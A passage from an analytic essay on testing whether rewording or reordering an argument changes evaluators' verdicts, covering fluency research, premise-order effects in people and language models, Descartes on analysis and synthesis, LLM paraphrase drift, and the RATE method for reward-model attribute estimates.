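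Conspiracy theories are Nguyen's more obvious example. They explain many unconnected events at once, and some even explain why experts disagree with them. The other example is large institutions' use of simple scores. At a university where Nguyen once worked, multiple-choice test results counted as evidence that a class taught critical thinking. The class's results then supported claims about the department, which in turn supported claims about the university's "core values". Everyone could see how each claim supported the next, which made it easy to forget to ask whether the tests measured critical thinking.

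The bad version of the medical argument works the same way. "The test finds 90% of cases, so a positive result means a 90% chance of disease" is shorter and easier to follow than the correct calculation. It leaves nothing to puzzle over, and a reader who stops there won't notice the missing step.

Nguyen's second premise needs the most support. Nguyen calls it a supposition and argues that it would explain a range of observations about conspiracy theories and institutions, but those observations have other possible explanations. People may adopt a conspiracy theory because their friends believe it, or rely on a score because their employer requires it. Nguyen considers the hypothesis plausible on the case so far and accepts that it needs more empirical research.

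The third premise has better evidence. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*, almost nobody could work out what a positive result meant from percentages, while almost 30% could do so from counts. Yet people rated the information as about equally useful in both formats. In the experiment by Schulz and colleagues, students found counts much easier to understand than the likelihood ratio, with median ratings of 19 for counts and −15 for the ratio on a scale from −50 to 50. Yet they did worse with counts than with the ratio on the problem with two tests.

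Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave 30 doctors and 56 students eight diagnostic problems stated in percentages. Between 65% and 93% of the answers to each problem were wrong. They scored each answer for both correctness and confidence, from −4 (wrong and very certain) to 4 (right and very certain). The average was −0.73, so wrong answers outweighed right ones even after allowing for how sure people were. Doctors did not score significantly higher than students, although senior doctors scored higher than junior ones.

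Given these results, it is better for a rephrasing test to ask evaluators a question they can answer only if they understood the version they read, such as how many of the people who test positive have the disease. Asking them whether the version was clear is a poor way to find out whether they understood it.

### Ease of reading and belief

Nguyen also draws on research into *fluency*, the ease with which people process information. In some studies, people were more likely to believe statements in a more legible font and to accept ideas they had met before. One possible reason is that easy reading is pleasant. Bullock et al. (2019) write that people associate ease of processing with positive feelings.

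Not all research on fluency has held up. A well-known experiment suggested that people reason more carefully when a problem is in a font that is hard to read. In a 2015 paper, Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect on how many people solved the problems. The original experiment tested reasoning rather than belief, so the failure to repeat its result doesn't refute the idea that easy reading makes statements more believable. But it does give testers a reason not to assume that a small change in how a page looks, such as a more legible font, will have a large effect on an evaluator's verdict.

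It can be reasonable to trust what is easy to read. Nguyen cites an analysis by Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, who found that ease is a useful guide to truth for people who meet more true statements than false ones. Clear writing can also be evidence that an argument is sound, perhaps because people who think unclearly also write unclearly. Suppose that authors with sound arguments write clearly 60% of the time and authors with unsound ones only 40% of the time. Clear writing then multiplies the odds that an argument is sound by 1.5, and a reader who began at 50% should move to 60%. If every author uses a language model that always writes clearly, clarity is no longer evidence of soundness. The estimate should then stay at 50%, and a reader who still raises it to 60% will trust too many arguments.

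Nguyen's account also suggests that polish can be more harmful than the simple model allows. In the table above, polish changed only the verdicts of people who didn't understand the argument. If a feeling of clarity makes readers stop checking, polish also lowers $u$. Suppose that 60% of readers would understand an argument with some effort, but a smooth version leads most of them to skip the effort, so $u$ falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and $b$ rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Acceptance of the good argument falls from 66% to 58%, and acceptance of the bad one rises from 18% to 42%. The test would detect this, because the difference between the arguments shrinks from 48 points to 16.

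### Should evaluators distrust clear arguments?

Nguyen's main proposal is that people should learn to be suspicious of ideas that are too easy and too satisfying, as many have learned to be suspicious of food that tastes a little too good. A feeling of great clarity should make them investigate more instead of less.

This is good advice if the suspicious reader goes back and checks the figures, because a reader who understands more can better separate good arguments from bad. But a reader who simply marks down clear arguments will accept fewer good ones as well as fewer bad ones, and might even prefer the percentage version of the medical argument because the count version seems too easy. That would discourage authors from explaining themselves, which would be a perverse result for a defence against manipulation.

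Manipulators can also adapt. In *Hostile Epistemology*, Nguyen describes avoiding drinks with beautiful labels, on the theory that their makers spend too much on marketing. If enough buyers did this, companies would start designing plain labels. Similarly, an author who expects readers to distrust smooth prose can add some technical detail and a few reservations. Nguyen accepts that no defence is perfect, and compares people to a fighter who exposes one part of the body by moving the shield to protect another.

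*Hostile Epistemology* also suggests intellectual playfulness, the habit of trying out other points of view for pleasure, which might lead someone out of a closed system of beliefs. That seems useful, but it's hard to build into a test. An evaluator might at least restate the argument in a different format before giving a verdict, for instance by turning its percentages into counts.

Nguyen takes the other suggestion from the philosopher William Wimsatt: people with limited time should expect to make mistakes and arrange to learn from them. This works only if they discover their mistakes. Jones and colleagues found that people who never learn the right answers may go on trusting a bad adviser. Nguyen notes that an engineer with a bad theory of bridges will find out when the bridges fall down, but moral and aesthetic questions have no such check.

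### The need for arguments of known quality

The same difficulty limits the test that compares good and bad arguments, because the tester must already know which arguments are good. For a single argument of unknown quality, the tester can't use the model to distinguish better understanding from added polish. If acceptance rises from 42% to 58%, the rewriter may have added polish that raised $b$ from 0.3 to 0.5. But the argument could equally be a good one that more people now understand, with $u$ rising from 0.2 to about 0.47. A fall in acceptance is just as ambiguous, because readers may have spotted a flaw in a bad argument or the rewriter may have muddled a good one.

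A tester could get around part of this problem by planting an error. Even without knowing whether an argument is sound, the tester can often be confident that a copy with a wrong figure or a missing step is worse. If rewriting both versions makes evaluators better at telling them apart, the rewriting has probably helped them understand that part of the argument. But planted errors may be more obvious than accidental ones, and much more obvious than those an author hides on purpose. Obertynski's experiment also shows that an attempt to weaken one version can fail.

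Another option is to test the rewriter instead of the argument. The tester could have a person or a language model rewrite many arguments whose quality is known, then use that rewriter on the argument in question only if the rewrites help evaluators tell good arguments from bad ones. This is sensible, but the arguments whose quality is easiest to establish tend to come from subjects such as mathematics and statistics, where someone can check the answer. A rewriter who helps readers judge arguments about the probability of a disease might make an argument about how much we can learn about one AI model from an experiment on another read better without making it easier to judge.

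## The order in which an argument is presented

A tester who doesn't trust any rewriter could leave the wording alone and change only the order of the sentences. This adds and drops no words, but it may change how readers understand the argument, because they rely partly on the order to work out which statements support which.

Here is the reasoning behind the 9% figure in the medical argument, set in a village and split into seven statements:

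1. Ten people in a village have a disease.
2. A test finds 90% of people who have the disease.
3. So the test correctly flags 9 people.
4. The other 990 people in the village do not have the disease.
5. The test flags 9% of people who do not have the disease.
6. So the test wrongly flags about 89 people.
7. So only about 9% of the people who test positive have the disease.

Statements 1 and 2 support statement 3, statements 4 and 5 support statement 6, and the two intermediate steps, 3 and 6, support the conclusion. Seven statements have 7! = 5,040 possible orders. The number that put every statement after whatever supports it is

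$$\frac{7!}{7 \times 3 \times 3} = \frac{5040}{63} = 80$$

If the seven statements are shuffled at random, the conclusion comes last, as it must, one time in 7. Statement 3 has to come last in its own group of three (1, 2 and 3), which happens one time in 3, and the same goes for statement 6 in its group. These events are independent, so all three happen one time in 63. The same method works for any argument in which each statement directly supports at most one other. Each statement is counted together with everything that supports it, directly or indirectly, and the chance that a random order puts every statement after its support is 1 divided by the product of these counts.

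A random shuffle has a 1.6% chance of keeping each statement after the ones that support it, and on average it reverses three of the six links between the statements. The chance is much lower for longer arguments. It is about one in 60,000 if eight premises support four steps in pairs, the four steps support two more, and those two support a conclusion.

Here is one of the other 4,960 orders:

> The test flags 9% of people who do not have the disease. So only about 9% of the people who test positive have the disease. Ten people in a village have the disease. So the test wrongly flags about 89 people. A test finds 90% of people who have the disease. The other 990 people in the village do not have the disease. So the test correctly flags 9 people.

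A reader could easily think that the author infers the conclusion from the false alarm rate, since both figures are 9%. An evaluator would be right to reject that argument, which is terrible. Deleting each "so" would remove the false claims about what supports what, but the reader would then have to work out the argument from seven unconnected statements. Since content includes the support that the author claims for the conclusion, the shuffled text either misstates the content or omits some of it.

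Some orders outside the 80 are also acceptable. An author can state the conclusion first and then give the other six statements in a supporting order, which allows another 80 orders. An author can also give each claim before its reasons, which allows 80 more. But these three sets together make up less than 5% of all orders.

The first 80 orders aren't equally easy to follow either. Suppose a reader has to remember each statement until it is used. In 48 of the orders, all four premises come before either intermediate step, so the reader has to remember four statements at once. In the other 32, the reader never has to remember more than three at once. Only eight orders, including the one in the numbered list, finish the reasoning for one intermediate step before starting on the other.

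### Context before or after

People also understand a text better if they know in advance what it is about. In a 1972 experiment by John Bransford and Marcia Johnson, people listened to a vague passage that begins "The procedure is actually quite simple. First you arrange items into different groups." The passage is about washing clothes, but it never mentions clothes or washing. According to InThinking, a revision site for students, 18 people learned the topic before hearing the passage, 17 learned it afterwards, and 17 never learned it. The Teaching Professor's *Having Knowledge Is Not the Same as Using It*, by the psychologist Stephen Chew, gives the average results as percentages:

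| Topic given | Rated comprehension | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Before the passage | 64% | 32% |
| After the passage | 30% | 15% |
| Never | 33% | 16% |

People who learned the topic after the passage did no better than people who never learned it. The comprehension scores are people's own ratings, which can be a poor guide to understanding, but recall also doubled when people learned the topic first. Bransford and Johnson wrote the passage to be baffling without its topic, so moving one sentence in an ordinary argument probably has a much smaller effect. Still, moving an argument's opening sentence to the end puts the reader in roughly the same position as the people who learned the topic afterwards.

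These people heard the passage once and couldn't go back. Readers usually can, and this seems to help. In *An Investigation of Lookbacks During Studying*, people read 24 pages of text and answered questions along the way. The researchers sent about half of them back to earlier information they now needed but had not fully understood, and those people understood the later material better. A tester who wants to limit the damage from an awkward order should therefore let the evaluator reread.

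### Premise order in human deduction

The order of premises can matter even in short arguments. When the premises are "A is to the left of B", "B is to the left of C" and "C is to the left of D", in that order, each shares a term with the one before it, so a reader can build up a single row. If "C is to the left of D" comes first and "A is to the left of B" second, the reader has to keep two separate pairs in mind until the third premise joins them. *The Predictive Power of Spatial Relational Reasoning Models* describes a study by Markus Knauff and colleagues in which people made errors on 39.7% of problems in the connected order and 50% in the disconnected one. When the break came only between the second and third premises, the error rate was 40.1%, almost the same as in the connected order. A later study replicated the effect, but *What Makes Mental Modeling Difficult?* also cites studies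 that found no disadvantage for disconnected premises.

Girotto, Mazzocco and Tasso (1997) found an order effect that depends on the type of inference. Take the following argument, whose form logicians call *modus tollens*:

> If she had the disease, the scan would show it. The scan does not show it. So she does not have the disease.

People often fail to draw this conclusion, but they drew it more often when the scan result came before the other premise. The order made no difference for *modus ponens*, the easier inference from "if she has the disease, the scan will show it" and "she has the disease" to "the scan will show it".

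Reversing the premises also had no significant effect on how often people committed the corresponding fallacies, such as inferring that she has the disease because the scan shows something. The new order therefore led to more valid conclusions without significantly more invalid ones, as one would expect if it improved understanding rather than making people readier to agree. The change keeps every word of the argument but isn't neutral, because it helps people draw valid conclusions.

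### Premise order in language models

Early experiments with language models found much larger effects. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, gave four models puzzles made of facts about Alice and rules with nonsense words, such as "If fum, then wozz". Solving them required only modus ponens, over and over. The researchers varied the order of the rules and counted an answer as correct only if the model wrote out a completely valid proof. These were the results for proofs that needed 12 rules, with no irrelevant ones in the puzzle:

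| Pairs of rules in the same order as in the proof | GPT-4-turbo | PaLM 2-L | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 96.5% | 88.0% | 30.0% |
| Three quarters | 76.0% | 74.5% | 1.0% |
| Half | 82.0% | 65.5% | 0.5% |
| A quarter | 84.5% | 59.5% | 2.0% |
| None (exact reverse) | 84.0% | 57.5% | 1.5% |

Every model did best when the rules followed the order of the proof, but the effect of other orders varied by model. The exact reverse was the worst order for PaLM 2-L, while GPT-4-turbo handled it better than some milder shuffles, perhaps because it could reason backwards from the conclusion. The most common error was usually inventing a fact. Models tended to use the rules in the order they appeared, and if the next rule didn't apply yet, they sometimes made up what it needed.

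Chen and colleagues also reordered sentences in school mathematics problems, and GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%, but this result is harder to interpret. In one problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills, loses ten bills on the way home, spends half of the rest, triples his money and changes it all into $5 bills. The reordered version mentions the lost bills last, just before the question. All four models got it wrong, and one subtracted ten $5 bills at the end, answering 290 instead of 240. A careful reader can still work out when Thomas lost the money, but stories usually relate events in the order they happened, so the errors are partly due to the new text. When preparing these problems, the researchers also looked for orders that made a model fail, so the drop is better evidence of what a bad order can do than of what a typical one does.

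Newer models are less affected by the order of premises in simple problems. Raemaekers, Finn and De Houwer (2025), in *Assessing the Relational Abilities of Large Language Models and Large Reasoning Models*, gave two Llama 3 models and two of OpenAI's open-weight models 13,640 problems about nonsense words, such as whether two words are the same if each is the opposite of a third. The models did about as well when the whole set was repeated with the premises in random order. But no problem had more than six premises, and the effect Chen and colleagues found grew with the number of rules.

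On harder problems, order still affected the performance of models built for step-by-step reasoning. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026), models received lists of conditions and had to decide whether all of them could be true together. Shuffling the conditions significantly affected performance in every family of problems, though in one family it helped, probably because it broke up chains of related conditions that had suggested the wrong structure. An author could deliberately order an argument to mislead in the same way, so shuffling can occasionally improve an argument's presentation, but the tester would see only that the verdict had changed.

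A model can give the same answer whatever the order and still represent the orders differently. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave 16 small models problems such as finding G(F(3)) from a list that included F(3) = 7, G(7) = −2 and some irrelevant rules. Each of 100 problems appeared in the same 50 orders. Tao compared how far apart a model's internal states were for different orders with how much they varied between problems in the same order. The models that solved more problems tended to separate the orders more clearly. The correlation was 0.86 in one setting but only 0.62 in the one with longer chains, where it was inconclusive after an adjustment for model size. These results don't show that representing the order helps a model to reason, but they suggest that a tester should compare verdicts and not treat a model's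 internal sensitivity to order as a fault in itself.

### The best order depends on the reader

A tester may not be able to avoid these problems by always using the clearest order, because there may be no order that is clearest for everyone. A statistician who reads the conclusion of the medical argument first can guess most of the calculation and only has to check the figures. Someone who has never thought about false alarms might find the same opening baffling, or decide it must be wrong.

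The best evidence that readers differ in this way comes from studies that vary how clearly a text connects its ideas. In *Are Good Texts Always Better* (McNamara and colleagues, 1996), students read versions of a science text that either made the links between sentences or the overall theme explicit, or left readers to work them out. Students who knew little about the subject did better with the well-connected text. Those who knew more could learn more from the less connected one, apparently because its gaps made them think about how the ideas fit together. This advantage appeared on questions that required deeper understanding, such as drawing inferences, but not on simple recall.

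This is only indirect evidence about order, since the versions differed in what they spelled out. The finding may also not be robust. In preliminary analyses reported in *Revisiting the Reverse Cohesion Effect*, prior knowledge strongly affected comprehension, but the connectedness of the text had no overall effect. That result neither supports nor refutes the earlier finding, since a more connected text could help beginners and hinder experts by similar amounts.

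If the finding is right, a rewrite that helps one evaluator can make another lazier. If a tester finds that a new order improves beginners' judgment and then uses it with experts, the experts might reach a worse verdict than they would have with the original.

### Descartes on discovery and proof

René Descartes faced a practical version of this choice in 1641. Some critics of his *Meditations* suggested that he set out its arguments as a geometer would, so that readers could grasp them at a glance. In his answer, the Second Replies, he separates the order of an argument from its method of proof. Order requires only that the first points can be known without the later ones, and that each later point depends only on those before it. Of the 5,040 orders, 80 satisfy this rule.

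The method can be either *analysis* or *synthesis*. Analysis shows how someone could have discovered the conclusion. Attentive readers understand the result as well as if they had found it themselves, but analysis can't compel lazy or reluctant readers, who may miss a small point and so fail to see why the conclusion follows. Synthesis starts from definitions, postulates and axioms, and proves one result after another. If readers deny a result, the author can force them to agree by showing that it was contained in what they have already accepted. *Analysis versus Synthesis* (Cunning and Nolan, 2016) points out that both methods have to respect the proper order. So even an author who follows that order has to decide whether to show how someone could find the conclusion or to make it hard to deny.

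Descartes chose analysis for the *Meditations*. He thought synthesis worked well in geometry because everyone readily accepts its starting points, and the only difficulty is deriving the consequences properly. In metaphysics the starting points are harder to accept, since they conflict with habits people have had since childhood. Readers could easily deny them if they were stated at the start without preparation. He also thought that readers of synthetic proofs usually believe they have learned more than they have.

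Descartes discusses a drawback of his choice. Analysis requires readers to cooperate and to put off looking for objections, and someone might reasonably complain that this means accepting the arguments before examining them. He replies that the complaint would be fair if he were distracting readers from better reasons, but that his own reasons begin with the most extreme doubt possible and the alternatives are only prejudices. This is not very reassuring, because an author who wanted to mislead people could ask for the same patience and give the same reply.

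### Agreement by small steps

Suppose that a private clinic wants a patient with a positive test to agree to surgery. It presents these statements one at a time and asks the patient to agree to each before showing the next:

1. It is better to treat a serious disease early than late.
2. A test that finds 90% of cases is a good test.
3. Sensible people act on the results of good tests.
4. Your test was positive.
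5. So you should have the operation now.

Each of the first four statements sounds harmless. The contested premise, that a positive result makes the disease likely enough to operate on, is never stated. It is hidden in the third statement, where "act on" could mean booking a biopsy when the patient agrees to it but must mean having surgery for the conclusion to follow. If the patient objects, the clinic can reply that the patient has already accepted every premise. Every statement comes after its support, so keeping to a supporting order doesn't prevent manipulation.

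Small steps can mislead even when every premise is fair. If an argument needs ten premises, and each is 95% likely to be true independently of the others, the chance that all ten are true is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

Someone who considers the premises one at a time may reasonably accept each. But if they then treat each one as certain, they will feel sure of a conclusion that the argument makes only 60% likely. Seeing all the premises at once makes it easier to notice how many must be true together.

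However, good teachers also proceed by small steps and often have good reason to delay the conclusion. Descartes waited until the sixth *Meditation* to argue that mind and body are distinct, because the argument depended on several earlier results. A student who hears a surprising theorem at the start of a lesson might spend the lesson resisting it. So neither small steps nor a delayed conclusion shows that an author is manipulating anyone.

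A more promising way to tell the difference is to show the reader the whole structure afterwards, including which statements support which, and ask whether they keep their verdict. A student who has understood a proof can usually look back over it and still accept it, often with more confidence. The clinic's patient can look at the five statements together and see that none of them rules out a false alarm. If an argument persuades people only while they can't see all of it, something other than their grasp of the reasons is probably persuading them.

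The check can go wrong if people keep a bad verdict because they don't like to admit a mistake, especially after agreeing aloud to every step. It can also go wrong if they give up a good one. A reader who sees the conclusion may find it so implausible that they decide one of the premises must be false. That is sometimes excellent reasoning, but it can also be the prejudice that the author was trying to get around. The tester can at least ask which premise the reader now rejects and why. A patient who says that "act on" changed its meaning has found a fault in the argument, while one who says only that the conclusion feels wrong might not have.

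Context may also come too late to help. The people who learned only after hearing the passage that it was about laundry remembered no more of it than those who never found out. An outline at the end may likewise not help a reader who has forgotten the details, so the reader needs the full text next to it and enough time to go through the argument again.

A tester can reduce the influence of earlier agreement by using two groups of evaluators. One group reads the argument in the author's order and gives a verdict, and the other sees the full structure from the start. If the second group accepts the argument much less often, the author's order is suspect, though the tester still has to find out whether that group spotted a flaw or just disliked the conclusion. To check the effect of order alone, the tester can draw several versions from the supporting orders instead of from all possible shuffles.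 Keeping reordering separate from rewording also helps. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with descriptions of who stands in front of whom. Some of its texts only shuffle the sentences, which separates the effect of shuffling from that of changing "Amy is in front of Bob" to "Bob is behind Amy".

The structure of a long argument is hard to see as a whole. Descartes thought readers would get the most from the *Meditations* if they could take in the whole work and its parts at the same time, but he expected even careful readers to find this hard. He therefore added a short version of some of the arguments in geometrical form. He left out much of the detail, partly because he feared that people would think the short version was enough and read the original less carefully.

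## What language models change when they rephrase

Testers now leave most of their rewriting to language models, which are fast and cheap. For *RATE* (2025), Reber, Richardson and colleagues paid roughly $60 to have a model rewrite 25,000 film reviews and then rewrite the results. But a model asked to change one thing about a text often makes other edits too, called *off-target changes*. If an evaluator's verdict differs after the rewrite, the tester can't tell whether the requested change or an off-target one caused the difference.

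### Numbers, certainty and conclusions

Numbers should be the easiest thing to preserve. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026), a model paraphrased 400 questions under instructions to keep every number, every name and the correct answer. The numbers no longer matched in 13 cases (3.25%). That rate is low for a short question, but if each paragraph of a ten-paragraph argument independently carried the same risk, the chance of at least one changed number would be 28%.

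Paraphrases could also supply a step that the original left to the reader. In one problem, someone had five pen pals and stopped writing to two of them, and the paraphrase referred to "the remaining 3". Like the total of 98 in the medical argument, this number follows from the original figures.

Models are much less reliable at preserving how certain a text sounds. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase single sentences from research papers and radiology reports, and used another model to judge which version expressed more certainty. Depending on the model, paraphrasing changed the certainty of 38% to 64% of the research sentences and 24% to 38% of the radiology sentences. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In one case, the paraphrase presented a lung disease as the explanation of a finding when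 the radiology report had given it as only one possible explanation.

Words like "may" and "suggests" are part of an argument's content. An evaluator can reasonably accept that a positive result *may* not justify surgery but reject the claim that it *does not*, because the two conclusions are different.

Larger models didn't reliably do better. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27% of the radiology sentences, compared with 29% for the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Better instructions helped a little. When the prompt also told the models to preserve meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the same certainty, the share of research sentences whose certainty changed fell from 51% to 40%. The instruction about certainty made increases and decreases about equally common, so the remaining changes roughly cancelled out in the average.

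A rewrite can reverse a premise. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, with an expert's comments on each, and asked for various kinds of revision. One student had argued that the perks of these cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and dropped the "perhaps", but still concluded that America was not ready. The new premise counts against that conclusion, so an evaluator who accepted the student's argument would be right to reject the rewritten one.

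The students' own revisions, made after reading the experts' comments, changed the meaning slightly and in different directions. The models' revisions changed it more, mostly in the same direction, making the essays more favourable to self-driving cars. Even when instructed to make minimal edits, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. Some of the changes may have been attempts to follow the experts' comments, which covered content as well as wording. A model given only the text and a request to rephrase it might make smaller changes.

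### Paraphrasing a paraphrase

A tester who wants many versions of an argument might ask a model to paraphrase it, then paraphrase the result, and so on. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, did this for 15 rounds with a range of models. One might expect the wording to wander further and further from the original. Instead it usually settled into alternating between two forms, so that each paraphrase resembled the one from two rounds earlier. They measured this with

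$$\tau = 1 - \text{average of } d(T_i, T_{i-2})$$

where $T_i$ is the text after round $i$ and $d$ is the share of characters that one would have to edit to turn one text into the other. If the wording repeats exactly every two rounds, $\tau$ is 1. GPT-4o scored 0.81 on English sentences and Llama 3 70B scored 0.60.

*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a simple example of repeated rephrasing. Starting from "We begin with a prologue", one small model alternated between "begin" and "start". Another never returned to the original and instead alternated between a sentence about how "the story" commences and one about how "the narrative" begins, although the original could equally have introduced an opera or a lecture.

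Wang and colleagues suggest that the cycles arise because paraphrasing is reversible, meaning that the original is always a possible paraphrase of its own paraphrase. Over successive rounds, the model also assigns higher probability to a few forms. Switching at random between four prompts or four models did not stop the cycles. Asking the model to polish or clarify a text, rather than paraphrase it, produced similar cycles.

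A tester who collects 15 successive paraphrases may have only about two different versions, both in a style that models tend to produce. If an evaluator gives all 15 the same verdict, that is much weaker evidence of a stable judgment than it seems.

Meaning can keep drifting when a text is paraphrased repeatedly. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences that Belem and colleagues studied after one paraphrase, and 40% after five. For research sentences, most of the damage came in the first round. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) reports that in long editing jobs, three leading models corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content over 20 interactions, through errors that were few but severe and easy to miss. Those jobs involved complicated edits to specialised files, such as textile patterns and music notation, so the figure doesn't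 indicate how often paraphrasing goes wrong, but it is another reason to make every version directly from the original.

### How RATE cancels off-target changes

If rewriters can't avoid off-target changes, perhaps a tester can cancel them out. Reber and colleagues designed a method for this, called RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators). They wanted to know how much a reward model's score depends on a particular attribute of a text, such as whether a film review is positive. The method takes four steps:

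1. Take a text that has the attribute, such as a positive review.
2. Ask a language model to remove the attribute and change nothing else.
3. Ask it to put the attribute back into the rewritten text, again changing nothing else.
4. Compare the scores of the two rewrites, ignoring the original.

For a text that lacks the attribute, the model adds it first and then removes it. The tester repeats this for many texts and averages the differences.

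Let $R$ be the score, and let $\text{Re}(y, 1)$ and $\text{Re}(y, 0)$ be rewrites of text $y$ with and without the attribute. The obvious estimate, for a text that starts out with the attribute, compares the original with one rewrite:

$$R(y) - R(\text{Re}(y, 0))$$

RATE replaces the original with the rewrite of the rewrite:

$$R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, 0), 1)) - R(\text{Re}(y, 0))$$

Reber and colleagues tested this on an attribute that shouldn't affect a film review's score, whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that did. One review began "It wsa great to see" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with "Great", but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. When the model changed the opening back to "It was great", the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score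 by two points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, zero. Across all the reviews, the error of the one-rewrite method grew as they added more typos, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

The method makes two assumptions. Let $W$ be 1 if the text has the attribute and 0 if not. Let $Z$ stand for everything the rewriter leaves unchanged, such as the topic, and $\xi$ for everything it might change by accident, such as spelling.

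- **Same errors both ways.** The off-target changes follow the same pattern whether the rewriter is adding the attribute or removing it.
- **Additivity.** The score is a sum of two separate parts, $Q(W, Z) + S(\xi)$, so an off-target change is worth the same number of points in every text that answers the same prompt.

RATE's average difference is then

$$\big(Q(1, Z) + \mathbb{E}[S(\xi)]\big) - \big(Q(0, Z) + \mathbb{E}[S(\xi)]\big) = Q(1, Z) - Q(0, Z)$$

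The off-target part appears on both sides and cancels. Reber and colleagues argue only that the method works when a reward model satisfies these assumptions, not that every reward model does.

They also used RATE to examine *length bias*, the supposed tendency of reward models to prefer longer answers. The simple way to look for it is to compare the average scores of long and short answers in an existing collection, but the long answers may also be better in other ways. Using RATE, Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length, and they suggest that the bias may be mainly an artifact of the simple comparison.

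This is plausible, though length is hard to isolate. A rewriter can't lengthen an answer without changing something else, because the extra words have to mean something. In one of their samples, the rewriter lengthened a terse list of the advantages of solid-state drives by adding explanations. The estimate therefore depends on what the rewriter adds.

### What RATE would measure in an argument

Suppose a tester wants to know how much an argument's authoritative tone affects readers' verdicts. Suppose also that the argument is hard to follow and that the rewriter clarifies every text it rewrites, whatever its instructions.

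The earlier model of understanding and acceptance, with the same made-up numbers, shows what would happen. The authoritative tone plays the part of polish, so it affects only readers who don't understand the argument, while clarifying the argument raises the share who do. The acceptance rates are:

| Version | Good argument | Bad argument |
|---|---|---|
| Original (obscure, authoritative) | 58% | 42% |
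| Obscure, plain tone | 42% | 26% |
| Rewrite (clear, plain tone) | 66% | 18% |
| Rewrite of the rewrite (clear, authoritative) | 74% | 26% |

The tone of the original adds 16 points for both arguments, but the tester can't observe this because the rewriter never produces an obscure text in a plain tone. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −8 points for the good argument and 24 for the bad one, so the tester would conclude that an authoritative tone puts people off good arguments. RATE gives 8 points for both, which is the right direction but only half of the effect.

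The rewriter clarifies both of the texts that RATE compares, so more readers understand them and fewer are left for the tone to influence. If the rewriter made the argument clear to everyone, RATE would show no effect from a tone that had won over about one reader in six in the original. That result might be correct for clear arguments, but a tester who suspects a particular text of manipulation needs to know how the original affected its readers, and RATE doesn't include the original in the comparison.

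The example also violates the additivity assumption. Clarifying the authoritative version raises acceptance of the good argument by 16 points and lowers acceptance of the bad one by 16, so the effect of clarity depends on the argument. The problem is worse if the tester wants to measure how well evaluators respond to soundness. The gap between the good and bad arguments is 16 points in their original form and 48 once both are clear. RATE would give the larger figure, which would make the evaluators seem three times as discerning as they were.

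Even where both assumptions hold, the errors cancel only on average. Someone studying a reward model can average over thousands of reviews, but someone testing a single argument could average only over rewrites of that argument, which may share the same errors.

One part of the method that carries over to arguments is comparing the original with the rewrite of the rewrite. The two are supposed to have the same tone, so if evaluators treat them differently, the rewriter must have changed something else. In the table, this check shows a 16-point difference for each argument. The difference doesn't show what the rewriter changed, but it is a reason not to use that rewriter.

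The second rewrite may also fail to restore the original content. In one of Reber and colleagues' samples, a sentence described some vegetables as "popular choices". When asked for a negative version, the model changed this to "unpopular choices", and when asked to make the result positive again, it wrote "unique and exciting options". The final version praises the vegetables but no longer claims that many people choose them, so if the sentence were a premise, the two rewrites would have replaced it with a different one.

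Reber and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth about how good a rewrite is, so the judgment is subjective. They say that in practice it is not too difficult to judge a rewrite by looking at it. That seems fair for a film review that was supposed to become negative, but it is less reassuring for an argument, because careful readers can disagree about whether the content has changed.

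Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, also consider perfect rewrites impossible, and note that an answer's length can change along with its clarity. They train the reward model to ignore such side effects by pairing two versions of an answer with an unrelated question and teaching the model to score them equally, since neither version answers that question.

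A tester could use the idea without training anything, by asking an evaluator how well the original medical argument and its rewrite each support an unrelated claim, such as one about house prices. Any preference would have to come from style. But this would measure the effect of style only where there is no reasoning to follow, so it couldn't show whether the rewrite had helped anyone understand the real argument.

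### Checking that the meaning survived

Testers usually try to catch bad rewrites with some check on meaning. The most common automatic check uses *embeddings*, which are long lists of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists $x$ and $y$ is often measured by

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert}$$

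which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Wang and colleagues used this to check their paraphrases. It is good at noticing that a rewrite has changed the subject. But two sentences about whether the benefits of self-driving cars outweigh the drawbacks are on the same subject and share most of their words, even if they give opposite answers. Belem and colleagues similarly warn that a rewrite can distort certainty while staying semantically close to its source.

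A stricter check is whether each text *entails* the other, meaning that if one is true, the other must be too. Suppose an argument concludes that a positive result does not by itself justify surgery, and a rewriter drops "by itself". The new conclusion entails the original, but the original does not entail the new one, because the new claim is stronger. Checking only whether the rewrite entails the original would miss this change.

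Even a perfect check of this kind would pass some rewrites that it shouldn't. The count versions of the medical argument with and without the total of 98 entail each other, because the total follows from the other figures, so the check can't detect that one is easier to follow. It also ignores emphasis and has the weaknesses of logical equivalence as a standard for whether two arguments are the same.

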